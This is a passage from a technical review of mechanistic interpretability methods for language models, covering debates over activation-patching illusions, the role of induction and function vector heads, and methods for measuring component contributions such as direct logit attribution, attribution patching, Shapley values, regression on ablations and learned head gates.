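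Makelov and colleagues reported a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a direction in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's unread part, and patching the whole layer did almost nothing. This may also explain the earlier finding that a small change to one layer's weights can often edit a fact even when that layer doesn't seem to store it. They showed that many of these edits closely resemble a change along one direction, which can succeed by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. An edit's success is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

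### The reply and what survives it

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the test for an illusion also rejects directions that nobody considers misleading.

Their example is a toy network from the original paper, which copies a number *x* to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the number to the output, since the output does not depend on the first unit and the second is always 0. Patching from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 along the diagonal of the first two units changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 5. Patching the third unit instead also gives 5.

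The third unit's direction also has an unread part, because a change in the second unit can offset a change in the third. When Wu and colleagues removed that part and patched along the remainder, the output was only 1.8, so the test classified the third unit as an illusion. But this calculation uses the remainder at its reduced length, and the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. The misleading diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling, because the network reads only one direction and both remainders lie along it. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6, which is higher than the genuine route's 1.8. Removing the unread part therefore can't distinguish the genuine route from the misleading one in this network.

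Makelov and colleagues noted that the labels are arbitrary in the toy network, because rotating the coordinates turns the misleading direction into the genuine one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP layer's neurons with signals from attention heads. Their interpretation therefore depends on treating heads and MLP layers as separate components, a division that anyone who assigns roles to components has already accepted.

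The two groups also disagreed about whether the direction in the MLP layer had much effect. Wu and colleagues regard a switch rate of about 4% as a failed search, and report rates of around 85% in their own work on another task. They add, correctly, that the logit difference can halve without any change in behaviour, for example if the right answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In this case, though, the average logit difference was about 3.5, so removing 46.7% of it takes the right name from about 33 times as probable as the wrong one to between six and seven times.

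Their own rerun of the experiment also suggests that the switch rate is too strict a measure for a single component. When they searched each head of layer 8 separately, the best direction in every head switched 0% of answers, so by this measure no head in the layer would have a role. Yet L8H6 and L8H10 are among the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as passing on the position signal, and leaving out either one harmed a search over all the heads together more than leaving out any other head.

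Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. A direction found that way may just insert a particular answer, and it would probably fail on other facts. The experiment on names doesn't have this weakness, because it used new names and templates for testing.

Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers. They object to the word "illusion" because they see the directions as ordinary facts about how a network arranges its representations. In their rerun, the switch rate was 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP layer's neurons, and they concluded that the neurons carry hardly any information about position. The two groups therefore agree on the role of this MLP layer. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper,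 *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which kept the word "illusion" in its title.

Even so, if a search finds a direction that changes the output when patched, this doesn't establish that the component normally carries the concept. Patching the whole component is a useful check. If that has no effect, the component could still contain two opposing signals that cancel each other in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely as a general explanation, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

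Finding which components write to the direction and which read it gives better evidence than the patch alone. Makelov and colleagues found that the four position-signalling heads write to the residual stream direction. They also found that this direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the name mover heads' attention is most sensitive. Identical directions would score 1, and random directions around 0.03.

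### Passing a synthetic test

A head can also have the ability that a test reveals and still matter little for the behaviour researchers credit to it. Induction heads are the best-studied example. Their usual score measures attention on repeated random tokens, so a high score shows that a head can find an earlier match. Many researchers went further and treated these heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

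Yin and Steinhardt tested this view by removing induction heads or function vector heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five, the overlap between the two top groups was 5 to 15%. But the scores are correlated, so the overlap grows as researchers remove more heads.

This overlap strongly affected the results. Yin and Steinhardt first removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, ranked by one score, ignoring the other. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy on prompts with examples more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function vector heads did. As they removed more heads, removing induction heads became as harmful as removing function vector heads. This experiment alone would have supported the usual view that induction heads are important for in-context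 learning.

When the researchers spared the top function vector heads, removing induction heads did little harm. In models above a billion parameters, it did no more harm than removing random heads. Sparing the top induction heads made much less difference to the damage from removing function vector heads. The earlier effect of removing induction heads had therefore come mainly from heads that scored highly on both tests. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects, so results from very small models may not apply to larger ones.

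The experiment doesn't fully separate the two mechanisms, though, because function vector heads tend to score high on induction even outside the spared top 2%. Many of the function vector heads that the researchers removed could also match repeated tokens to some degree, which may have helped the model do the tasks. The results are evidence against the importance of heads that do little besides induction.

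The older view was plausible because accuracy on prompts with examples began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, but accuracy kept rising long afterwards. In the seven Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints from training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, so a role assigned to one of them at an early checkpoint would be wrong by the end of training. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that moved in the opposite direction.

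Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the later function vector mechanism. The heads whose induction scores fall may instead perform both operations, and their scores may fall because their attention serves more purposes. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation, partly because removing function vector heads that are not among the top induction heads still harms performance a lot. Preventing induction heads from forming during training would test that explanation more directly.

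Ablation can only show what a finished model depends on. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, instead tried to strengthen induction during training to see whether in-context learning improved. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, either on natural text alone or on natural text interspersed with short synthetic snippets. Each snippet repeated a sequence of 20 random tokens, in the original order in one version and in reverse in another. A third version mixed the two. The snippets were most frequent at the start of training and gradually faded out. Models of the same size received the same amount of computation.

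In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made strong induction heads appear earlier in the network, by about three layers at 0.13 billion parameters and two at 0.5 billion. Few-shot performance hardly changed. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best average with snippets at the smallest size was 22.5, compared with 22.7 for natural text alone. At the middle size, it was 23.9, compared with 23.6. Results were also similar on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking the next item in a series.

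The results for the largest models support the paper's title less well. Sabry and Belz write in their summary that the snippets reliably increased induction activity. But in their measurements at 1 billion parameters, induction activity peaked earlier and higher in the model trained only on natural text, which also had more heads with a positive score and did best on the simple tasks. Stronger induction therefore accompanied better performance at that size, and the evidence that the two can be separated comes from the smaller models.

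Sabry and Belz also removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer (one head per layer in models this small) and compared the result with removing the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in the average score on the simple tasks.

| Model size | Training data | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | Natural text only | −22.6% | +17.0% |
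| 0.13 billion | With same-order snippets | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | Natural text only | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5 billion | With same-order snippets | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | Natural text only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1 billion | With same-order snippets | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads in every row, and did the most harm in models that had never seen the snippets. One explanation is that the snippets spread the ability over more heads, so the model depended less on each one. However, removing random heads from the smallest model produced a 17% improvement, which suggests that the results may be noisy. The snippets also displaced natural text and made the models worse at predicting it, which could have hidden a benefit from stronger induction.

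The table is compatible with the finding that induction heads matter no more than random ones. Sabry and Belz chose the heads by induction score alone, and Yin and Steinhardt got the same kind of result when they did so in their first experiment. Sabry and Belz's models also had no more than a billion parameters, while the effect fell to the level of random heads only in larger models. To credit a head with a behaviour, researchers need to remove it while sparing heads with related abilities, and to measure the behaviour itself. A score on random tokens is a good way to choose candidates for that experiment.

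### Restoring the context instead of the operation

Restoring a head's original output brings back everything in it, which may be much more than the researcher has in mind. If a behaviour breaks when the head is removed and recovers when its output is restored, this can therefore look like stronger evidence for a particular role than it is. Quirke's 2026 experiments tested whether such a head also carries the specific operation requested in the prompt.

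Quirke used three instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from five task families: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, the order of dates, and clock times. Each family contained competing operations, such as adding and subtracting hours. The experiments tested separately for the four kinds of evidence mentioned earlier: necessity, decodability (readable information about the task), repair within the same prompt, and transfer to another prompt. Necessity here also required more damage to one task family than to the others. In the transfer tests, the head's output came from a source prompt that asked for a different operation, and a successful transfer would move the model towards the source prompt's answer.

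The clock-time results in Qwen show how misleading the first three can be. Removing the five selected heads lowered the right answer's score by 1.875 nats on clock times, but by at most 0.486 nats in any other task family. Quirke then studied the leading head, L0H0. Restoring its output over the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer repaired only 6%. These results make it look as if the head reads the request and selects addition or subtraction.

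The size of the effect in the transfer experiment cannot be used to judge whether the head carries the choice of operation. When Quirke inserted the head's output from a prompt that asked for the other operation, the log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209 nats. If the head carried the choice of operation, the rise should have been much smaller with source prompts that asked for the same operation as the target but differed in context, but it was 1.338 nats. Answers that were impossible or in the wrong format also became more probable, because the patch had imported general context from the source prompt.

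In other cases, the repair was almost complete and the transfer did nothing useful.

| Head and task | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in the source's answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen L0H0, clock times | 0.82 | +1.209 nats (control: +1.338) |
| Llama L8H11, comparing numbers | 0.95 | −0.210 nats |
| Llama L0H5, properties of digits | 1.00 | +0.001 nats |
| Mistral L25H12, order of dates | 1.02 | +0.001 nats |

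Quirke used further controls to rule out other explanations. In one, the source and target had the same answer but required different operations, to test whether the patch merely carried the answer. In another, the target received its own original output, which should change nothing, so any change reveals an error in the procedure. A third used a random patch of matching size to measure how much any disturbance changes the output.

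Decodability was also weak evidence. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the task families at least as well as the selected heads. Task information is apparently available in many places, so being able to decode it from a head does little to distinguish that head from other heads in the same layer.

Even necessity looked less task-specific when Quirke examined actual answers. Head L23H12 in Qwen ranked first for arithmetic because removing it lowered the probability of right answers more there than elsewhere. On a larger set of prompts, removing it turned 9.2% of arithmetic answers from right to wrong, compared with 10.0% in the most affected other family, where the errors mainly involved clock times. The head acted almost entirely at the answer, where it seemed to support the right choice whatever the task, so calling it an "arithmetic head" would have been misleading.

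The failure to find transfer also has limits. Quirke applied the full set of controls to only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task family, using fixed templates and 25 prompts per family. The main experiments patched attention heads, so MLP layers or directions in the residual stream could still carry a transferable operation. Larger models and models trained for long reasoning may also behave differently.

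How much a negative result shows also depends on whether the method could have detected the effect, so Quirke tried the method on cases where transfer should be possible. When the prompt left the operation open, adding a known function vector to Qwen raised its success on comparison prompts from 0.267 to 0.800. The vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation. Quirke also trained three tiny models to add and subtract. One developed a compact signal for the operation in its residual stream, and changing that signal raised the rate of answers for the other operation from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random control. The other two developed no strong signal of this kind, so they couldn't be used to test the method.

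Neither success came under the conditions of the main experiments, in which the patch went into an attention head of a full-sized model and had to overcome an explicit instruction. The method might miss a real operation under those conditions, so failed transfer does not prove that a head plays no part in selecting an operation. Many useful heads may do work that makes sense only within the prompt they are processing. The evidence supports the claim that L0H0 is necessary for Qwen to process clock-time prompts, but not the claim that it determines whether the model adds or subtracts.

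## How to measure a component's contribution over many inputs

Prompts about clock times can't show how much a head contributes when the model processes its usual text. To measure that, a researcher needs a number for a component's contribution on each input and a way to summarise those numbers. The methods differ enormously in how much computation they need. Scoring GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP layers on 1,000 passages can take as few as 1,000 runs of the model, while the most thorough method would need more runs than anyone could carry out.

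### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest method needs one ordinary run per passage. Write the final residual stream as *r* = *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ, with the token embedding counted as one of the outputs. The final normalisation divides the stream by a number ρ, which in most recent models is the root mean square of the stream's entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Let *w* be the output matrix's row for the right answer minus its row for a wrong one, with the learned weights included. Then

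logit(right) − logit(wrong) = *w*·*r* / ρ = (*w*·*c*₁ + … + *w*·*c*ₙ) / ρ

so component *i* directly contributes *w*·*c*ᵢ / ρ to the difference.

Researchers can check their calculation because the contributions must add up to the model's own result. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, did this for Qwen3-4B on prompts that give sentences made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar". Their sums matched the model's logit difference to within 0.045 nats on average.

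For example, suppose a stream has two entries, four components write to it, and *w* = (4, −2). The components' outputs add up to (4, 4), which has a root mean square of 4, so ρ = 4.

| Component | Output | *w*·*c* | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (4, 1) | 14 | +3.5 |
| Head B | (1, −1) | 6 | +1.5 |
| MLP layer C | (−1, 2) | −8 | −2.0 |
| MLP layer D | (0, 2) | −4 | −1.0 |
| Total | (4, 4) | 8 | +2.0 |

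The right answer leads by 2, which makes it about seven times as probable as the wrong one. Head A alone contributes more than the lead because C and D make negative contributions.

The calculation keeps ρ at its value from the normal run. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) calls this a fixed-scale approximation. If A is removed and the other three components keep their outputs, the stream becomes (0, 3), ρ falls to 2.12, and the logit difference is −2.83. Subtracting A's contribution from the total would have given a prediction of −1.5.

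Holding ρ fixed can also give a component credit when it has no effect on the logit difference. Suppose a fifth component adds (4, 4) to the stream. This doubles both the stream and ρ, so the logit difference stays at 2, but the formula gives the new component a contribution of 1 and halves the other components' contributions. *READ* (2026), which studies a model that classifies video, raises the same objection and averages the gradient of the normalised output over each layer's change to the stream. A single gradient at the end would be inaccurate, since the median layer in that model moved the stream by 23.8% of its length and the first layer moved it by 97%.

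Direct contributions can be split further. A head's output is itself a sum over the tokens it attends to, so

contribution of a head from token *s* = attention weight on *s* × (*w* · what the head writes for *s*) / ρ

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) breaks contributions down by head and source token in this way. Researchers can use this split to check a head's proposed role on any text. If a head copies names, for example, most of its contribution should come from the names it attends to. A finer split can also reveal contributions that offset each other in the total. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the final layer contributed +0.7 logits overall. Features in that layer related to checking and verification contributed +3.5, but other features offset most of it.

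Direct logit attribution can leave out much of a component's influence, because it attributes the answer to the last component that writes it, even if an earlier one supplied it. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found that heads in layers 21 to 29 collect the labels from the matching examples, while heads in layers 30 to 35 write most of the answer. Changing the prompts so that the other label was right moved the logit difference by 1.33 nats. The late heads directly accounted for 1.12 nats of this and the collecting heads for only 0.36, while late MLP layers offset some of the total. In a separate experiment on similar prompts, however, replacing the outputs of just twenty collecting heads produced 60% of the change.

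*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) tries to correct the resulting bias against early heads by reading them through a tuned lens, a separately trained map from intermediate layers to the model's predictions.

### Choosing the text and the average

The example compared a right answer with a wrong one, but ordinary text has no designated wrong answer. A researcher can instead compare a token's logit with the average logit over the vocabulary, as Oskin (2026) does in *Through the Looking Glass*. The researcher must also decide which token to score. Rushing and Nanda scored the correct next token, which shows how much a component helps predict the text. Oskin scored the model's top prediction, which shows what produced the output, whether or not it was right.

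A component's measured contribution also depends on which predictions are included. Oskin included only predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 30%, and found that confident predictions depend on fewer components. Two samples from the same corpus can therefore give different results if one contains more confident predictions. Sampling from many documents also helps, because tokens in the same document often share a topic and repeated names.

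The researcher can summarise these scores in several ways. Suppose a head contributes +4, +1, −3 and −1 on four passages and 0 on six others.

| Summary | Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | (4 + 1 − 3 − 1) / 10 | 0.1 | Net help towards the scored tokens |
| Mean size | (4 + 1 + 3 + 1) / 10 | 0.9 | How much the head does in either direction |
| Share of inputs | 4 passages beyond ±0.5, out of 10 | 40% | How often the head is active |
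| Mean of the top 10% | Largest contribution by size | 4 | What the head does at its strongest |

Only the signed mean adds up across all components to the model's average logit difference. But it can be near zero for a head that makes large contributions, because positive and negative contributions cancel. The other summaries guard against this. Readers need to know which summary is the basis for a claim about what a component "mostly" does.

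The treatment of signs can also change how many components seem to matter for a single prediction. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, divided it into 46,080 single neurons and single channels of attention heads, and counted how many of these components, starting with the largest contributor, it takes to reach 90% of the total contribution. With the same contributions in each case, the median count was 53 when positive and negative contributions offset each other in the total, 11,974 when the total included only positive contributions, and 23,971 when it included the absolute value of every contribution.

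Oskin argues for the net total and has evidence that the top-ranked components matter. Removing them often changed the prediction, while removing the same number at random changed it in at most 5% of cases. But some components push against a prediction, and a net total is a poor guide to their roles.

In their study of circuits, Li and Subramani judged components by the share of inputs on which they scored highly. For each prompt they selected the highest-scoring components, for example the top 10%, and kept those selected on at least half of the prompts. This prevents a few prompts with extreme scores from dominating, but the result depends on the threshold. With one of their scoring methods, the components kept at the 50% threshold made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's own selection. When they kept only components selected on every prompt, the average fell to 38.5%. For single neurons,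 the figure was only 3.9% even at the 50% threshold, so the important neurons mostly differed from prompt to prompt.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching includes influence that passes through later components, and still avoids a separate intervention for each one. Let *M* be the output measure, such as a logit difference, let *a* be a component's output and let *a*′ be the value that would replace it. The exact effect of the replacement is *M*(*a*′) − *M*(*a*). The estimate is

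estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) · (gradient of *M* with respect to *a*)

The gradient is the rate at which *M* changes when the component's output changes slightly and all later layers respond. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant from *a* to *a*′.

One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for every component. According to *AtP* (2024), scoring all of them on a pair of matched prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Ordinary text has no matched prompt, so a researcher can use the component's average output as *a*′. Once the averages are known, 1,000 passages take 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, however many components the model has. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) contrasts this with exact patching, which needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. It also warns that the linear estimate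 can have large errors because it misses curvature.

For example, suppose a component's output is a single number *a* and *M* = 4*a* − *a*². Raising *a* from 0 to 2 raises *M* from 0 to 4. The gradient at 0 is 4, so the estimate is 2 × 4 = 8, twice the true effect. Lowering *a* from 2 to 0 reduces *M* by 4, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so the estimate is also 0. A component can therefore seem irrelevant just because its effect has levelled off. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), an early application of the method, traced several of its outliers to flattening curves of this kind.

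Integrated gradients reduce the error by taking the gradient at several points between the two values:

estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) · (average gradient at *m* points between *a* and *a*′)

With two points in the example, at 0.5 and 1.5, the gradients are 3 and 1. Their average is 2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 4. Points at 1 and 2, the ends of the two steps, would give gradients of 2 and 0 and an estimate of 2. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints because their error shrinks as 1/*m*², where *m* is the number of points, while the error from endpoints shrinks as 1/*m*. Both methods need *m* backward passes.

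A popular version, EAP-IG, places the points between the two inputs instead of between two outputs of one component. All components have partly changed at each point, so the score is no longer a pure estimate of the effect of changing only one component.

The choice of estimator can affect the results more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that passes the output's score back through the layers while keeping the total the same. On the same prompts, the two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Of the components that either method selected for a task, both selected 23%. When EAP-IG selected components for two different tasks, the overlap was 56%. Researchers with enough compute should therefore verify high-ranking components by intervening on them.

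### Ablating a component across a corpus

The exact alternative is to replace the component's output throughout a body of text and measure the damage:

loss change = average over passages of (loss with the component replaced − loss of the intact model)

For each passage, this takes one run of the intact model and one run per component. Scoring GPT-2 small's 156 components on 1,000 passages would take 157,000 runs. McDougall and colleagues measured L10H7 this way.

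The loss can compare the altered model's predictions with the actual next token, to measure whether a component improves predictions, or with the intact model's predictions, to measure how much the component affects them. Suppose that removing a head raises the probability of the correct token from 50% to 60% on one passage and lowers it from 60% to 50% on another. The loss on the actual tokens falls by 0.18 nats on the first passage and rises by 0.18 nats on the second, so the average change is zero. The distance from the intact model's predictions is above zero on both passages. Li and Janson use the comparison with the intact model to define a component's importance.

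A fall in the correct token's logit is a less reliable measure. Removing components shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and inflates the logits. Oskin therefore measures the difference between the correct token's logit and that of its strongest competitor. On GPT-2, using raw logits gave a negative ratio of actual damage to the damage predicted from direct contributions, which makes no sense as a measure of damage.

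The replacement value matters here too, especially when many components change at once. Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they had identified in Qwen3-4B were enough to answer their labelling prompts, by replacing the outputs of all other heads at the final position. When the replacements were averages from natural text, keeping the identified heads worked no better than keeping none. When they were averages from closely matched prompts, the identified heads did much better than a random set. An average over a broad corpus is a natural replacement for one head on that corpus, but replacing about a thousand heads with such averages on a specialised prompt can put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

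Corpus-wide ablation measures a component's total effect on the chosen text, but it doesn't show the path that effect takes through the network. It also tests each component only with every other component still present.

### Dividing credit between components

Ablating one component at a time can miss components that matter as a group. Gao and Gao removed each of 288 heads in Llama-3.2-3B separately, and no removal changed the preference for the right label by more than 0.12 nats, which looked like noise. They then removed the 24 heads that had seemed to suppress the right label most, all at once, and the preference rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

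The simplest examples of the problem are the "or" circuit, where C needs either A or B, and the "and" circuit, where C needs both. Each circuit produces a result worth 1, but the separate effects of removing A and removing B add up to 0 in the "or" circuit and 2 in the "and" circuit.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the result so that the shares always add up to the total. Imagine starting with every component switched off and turning them on one at a time. A component's Shapley value is the average change when it comes on, taken over every possible order. If *V*(A) is the result with only A on, then for two components

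value of A = ½ × [*V*(A) − *V*(neither)] + ½ × [*V*(A and B) − *V*(B)]

| | "Or" circuit | "And" circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Change when A comes on before B | 1 | 0 |
| Change when A comes on after B | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |
| Loss from removing only A | 0 | 1 |

By symmetry, B also gets one half, so the shares add up to 1 in both circuits. But the Shapley values are identical even though the circuits work differently. They divide credit fairly between interchangeable components but don't show whether either component is enough on its own or both are needed. To find that out, the researcher has to look at the separate effects in the table.

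The calculation needs a result for every combination of components, so it is feasible only for small groups. With 144 heads, there are 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁴³. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies the calculation within one head, treating the query, key and value inputs as the components. Each input can come from the clean or the corrupted prompt, so there are only eight combinations, and the three shares add up to the head's total importance. This helps with role claims because it separates the importance of where a head attends from the importance of what it copies.

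Researchers therefore sample. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, studied 67 grammatical constructions in BERT and RoBERTa, two older models with 144 heads each. They measured how turning each head on or off changed the model's accuracy at judging which of two sentences was grammatical. They averaged this change over random orders of turning heads off, ignoring the part of each order in which fewer than half of the heads were still on. They stopped sampling a head once they could tell with 90% confidence whether its value was positive or negative.

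Stopping once the sign of a head's score is clear leaves the score's size less certain, so heads with similar scores may be ranked in the wrong order. The margin of error for *t* samples also includes a term of about 10.2/*t*, no matter how little the measurements vary, so establishing the sign of a head that contributes one percentage point of accuracy takes more than 1,000 samples. Ignoring cases with few active heads makes the result closer to that of ordinary single-head ablation, which can miss heads that substitute for each other.

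### Regression on random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, estimate joint credit with a regression, a method they call COAR. For a single input, they switch off a random set of components and record the output. After many repetitions, they fit

predicted output = *b* + sum of *w*ᵢ over the components left on

by choosing *b* and the weights *w*ᵢ that minimise the squared error. The weight *w*ᵢ is the component's estimated contribution on that input, and averaging it over inputs gives an aggregate score.

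They tested the method by predicting the results of new random ablations. In GPT-2, they treated 64,512 individual weight vectors as components and switched off 2.5% at a time while the model read short children's stories. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.85 with the actual results. For Phi-2, a larger model answering yes-or-no questions about a text, the average was 0.66. In an image classifier with 5% of components switched off, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of single ablations.

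The share of components switched off determines how far the scores reflect joint effects, as the "or" and "and" circuits show. Suppose each component is switched off independently with probability *p*. In the "or" circuit, A matters only when B is off, so the regression gives A a weight of *p*. In the "and" circuit, A matters only when B is on, so its weight is 1 − *p*. If *p* is 50%, both weights are one half, the same as the Shapley values. If *p* is 2.5%, they are 0.025 and 0.975, almost the same as the results of removing A alone. Regression with a small ablation fraction can therefore give very little weight to two components that back each other up. Larger fractions would help, but they also disturb the model more.

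COAR takes a lot of compute. Shah and colleagues made 200,000 random ablations for each of 1,000 stories, or 200 million runs. When they used a fifth as many ablations in an image model, the correlation fell only from 0.70 to 0.65, so smaller samples may be adequate. They switch components off by setting weights to zero, so the scores also have the problems of zero ablation.

With scores for individual inputs, researchers can look for components that matter more for one kind of input than for others. Shah and colleagues take the difference between a component's average scores on target and reference inputs, and divide it by its standard error. They used this measure to select eight of the 22,720 components in an image classifier. Removing the eight cut accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy hardly changed. This result is better evidence of a specialised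 role than a high score on the target inputs alone, although the role belongs to the eight components as a group.

### Learned gates

Causal head gating searches for useful combinations of heads by gradient descent, so it is much cheaper than testing hundreds of thousands of random ones. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a gate *G* between 0 and 1. They leave the model's weights alone and adjust only the gates, to minimise

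loss = −(log-probability of the correct text) − λ × (sum of the inverse sigmoid of each gate)

The inverse sigmoid grows as a gate approaches 1 and falls as it approaches 0, and Nam and colleagues cap it at both ends. The extra term matters most for heads that hardly affect the task, because changing their gates barely changes the log-probability. A positive λ moves these gates towards 1, and a negative λ moves them towards 0. The researchers first fit the gates without the extra term. Starting from those values, they then fit one set with positive λ (*G*⁺) and another with negative λ (*G*⁻). They compare the two sets to give each head a score for each of three labels.

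| Label | *G*⁺ | *G*⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: the head helps with the task | High | High | *G*⁻ |
| Interfering: the head makes the task harder | Low | Low | 1 − *G*⁺ |
| Irrelevant: the head makes little difference | High | Low | *G*⁺ × (1 − *G*⁻) |

For example, a head with *G*⁺ = 0.95 and *G*⁻ = 0.05 scores 0.05 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and 0.90 for irrelevance. The method needs no matched prompts, works with any text and takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

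Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models on three kinds of task, repeating each fit with ten random seeds. Across the tasks, 84.0% of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitating or interfering in at least one seed, but few did so in every seed.

| Task | Facilitating in at least one seed | Facilitating in every seed | Interfering in at least one seed | Interfering in every seed |
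|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 68–73% | 0.7–1.5% | 51–59% | 0–0.2% |
| Common sense | 57–75% | 3.0–18.7% | 22–56% | 0–0.6% |
| Mathematics | 74–81% | 18.3–38.3% | 14–47% | 0.1–1.3% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads that can each perform a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. The "or" circuit shows how this could happen. When the fit favours closed gates, it needs to keep only A or B, and which one it keeps can be random, so A can look facilitating in one run and irrelevant in the next. Ordinary instability in the fitting could produce some of the same variation, and each head has ten chances to cross the threshold over ten runs. In either case, a label from a single run is weak evidence, and researchers should report how often it recurs.

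Because the labels don't identify a head's operation, Nam and colleagues also fit gates that preserve performance on one version of a task and destroy it on another. To do this, they subtract the loss on the version to forget from the loss on the version to keep. In one experiment, one version presented the task through ten examples and the other presented the same task through a written instruction. They tested the gates on a task they had left out of the fitting.

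When the held-out task was turning singular nouns into plurals, gates fitted to preserve performance with examples and suppress it with instructions lowered accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to zero with instructions. Gates fitted for the opposite purpose lowered accuracy with examples to zero, but they also lowered accuracy with instructions, which they were meant to preserve, to 21%. Some heads are therefore specific to the way a prompt presents the task, but the gates only partly separated the two kinds of prompt.

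*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that learns a single ranking of components for sets of every size. At each training step, the method picks a random number *k*, keeps roughly the *k* highest-scoring components, and gives the rest values from a matched prompt. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. When applied to connections between components, the method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding circuits, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

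The benchmark measures the selected parts' logit difference relative to the full model's. Parts that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means the selected parts favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. A high rank is evidence that a part supports the answer once competing parts have been replaced, but its contribution in a normal run may differ.

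## When an average hides what a component does

An aggregate score reduces a component's behaviour on thousands of inputs to one number, so components that behave very differently can get the same score. Large effects in opposite directions may cancel, or the sample may contain few inputs on which the component matters. The result may also depend on the sample and the cut-off, or several components may perform the computation together. Researchers can check for each of these problems, often by reporting a second number alongside the average.

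### Contributions that cancel

When a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, some heads support the right answer and others oppose it. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, calls the supporting heads writers and the opposing heads cancellers. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the study of the gift sentences.) The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters.

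Each prompt shows four pairs of digits, each with the label A or B, and then a fifth pair for the model to label. A hidden rule determines the labels. For example, if sums above 7 get an A, the pair 3,5 gets an A and the pair 1,2 gets a B. In the "hierarchical" task, the rule compares a digit or the sum with a threshold, or the two digits with each other. In the "modular" task, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The output measure is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

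Wang chose the heads in two steps and then tested them on new prompts:

1. On 192 prompts, Wang measured each head's direct contribution and how much it changed when the example labels were shuffled. This gave 20 to 30 candidates for each combination of model and task.
2. On 200 pairs of prompts with the same question but different rules, Wang patched each candidate's direct route to the output. Heads that moved the output at least 5% of the way towards the clean result became writers, and heads that moved it at least 5% the other way became cancellers.
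3. With these lists fixed, Wang removed the writers, the cancellers, and then both groups on 500 held-out prompts.

The table shows the results of setting the heads' outputs to zero. The middle columns give the change in the output measure, in nats.

| Task and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before and after removing cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
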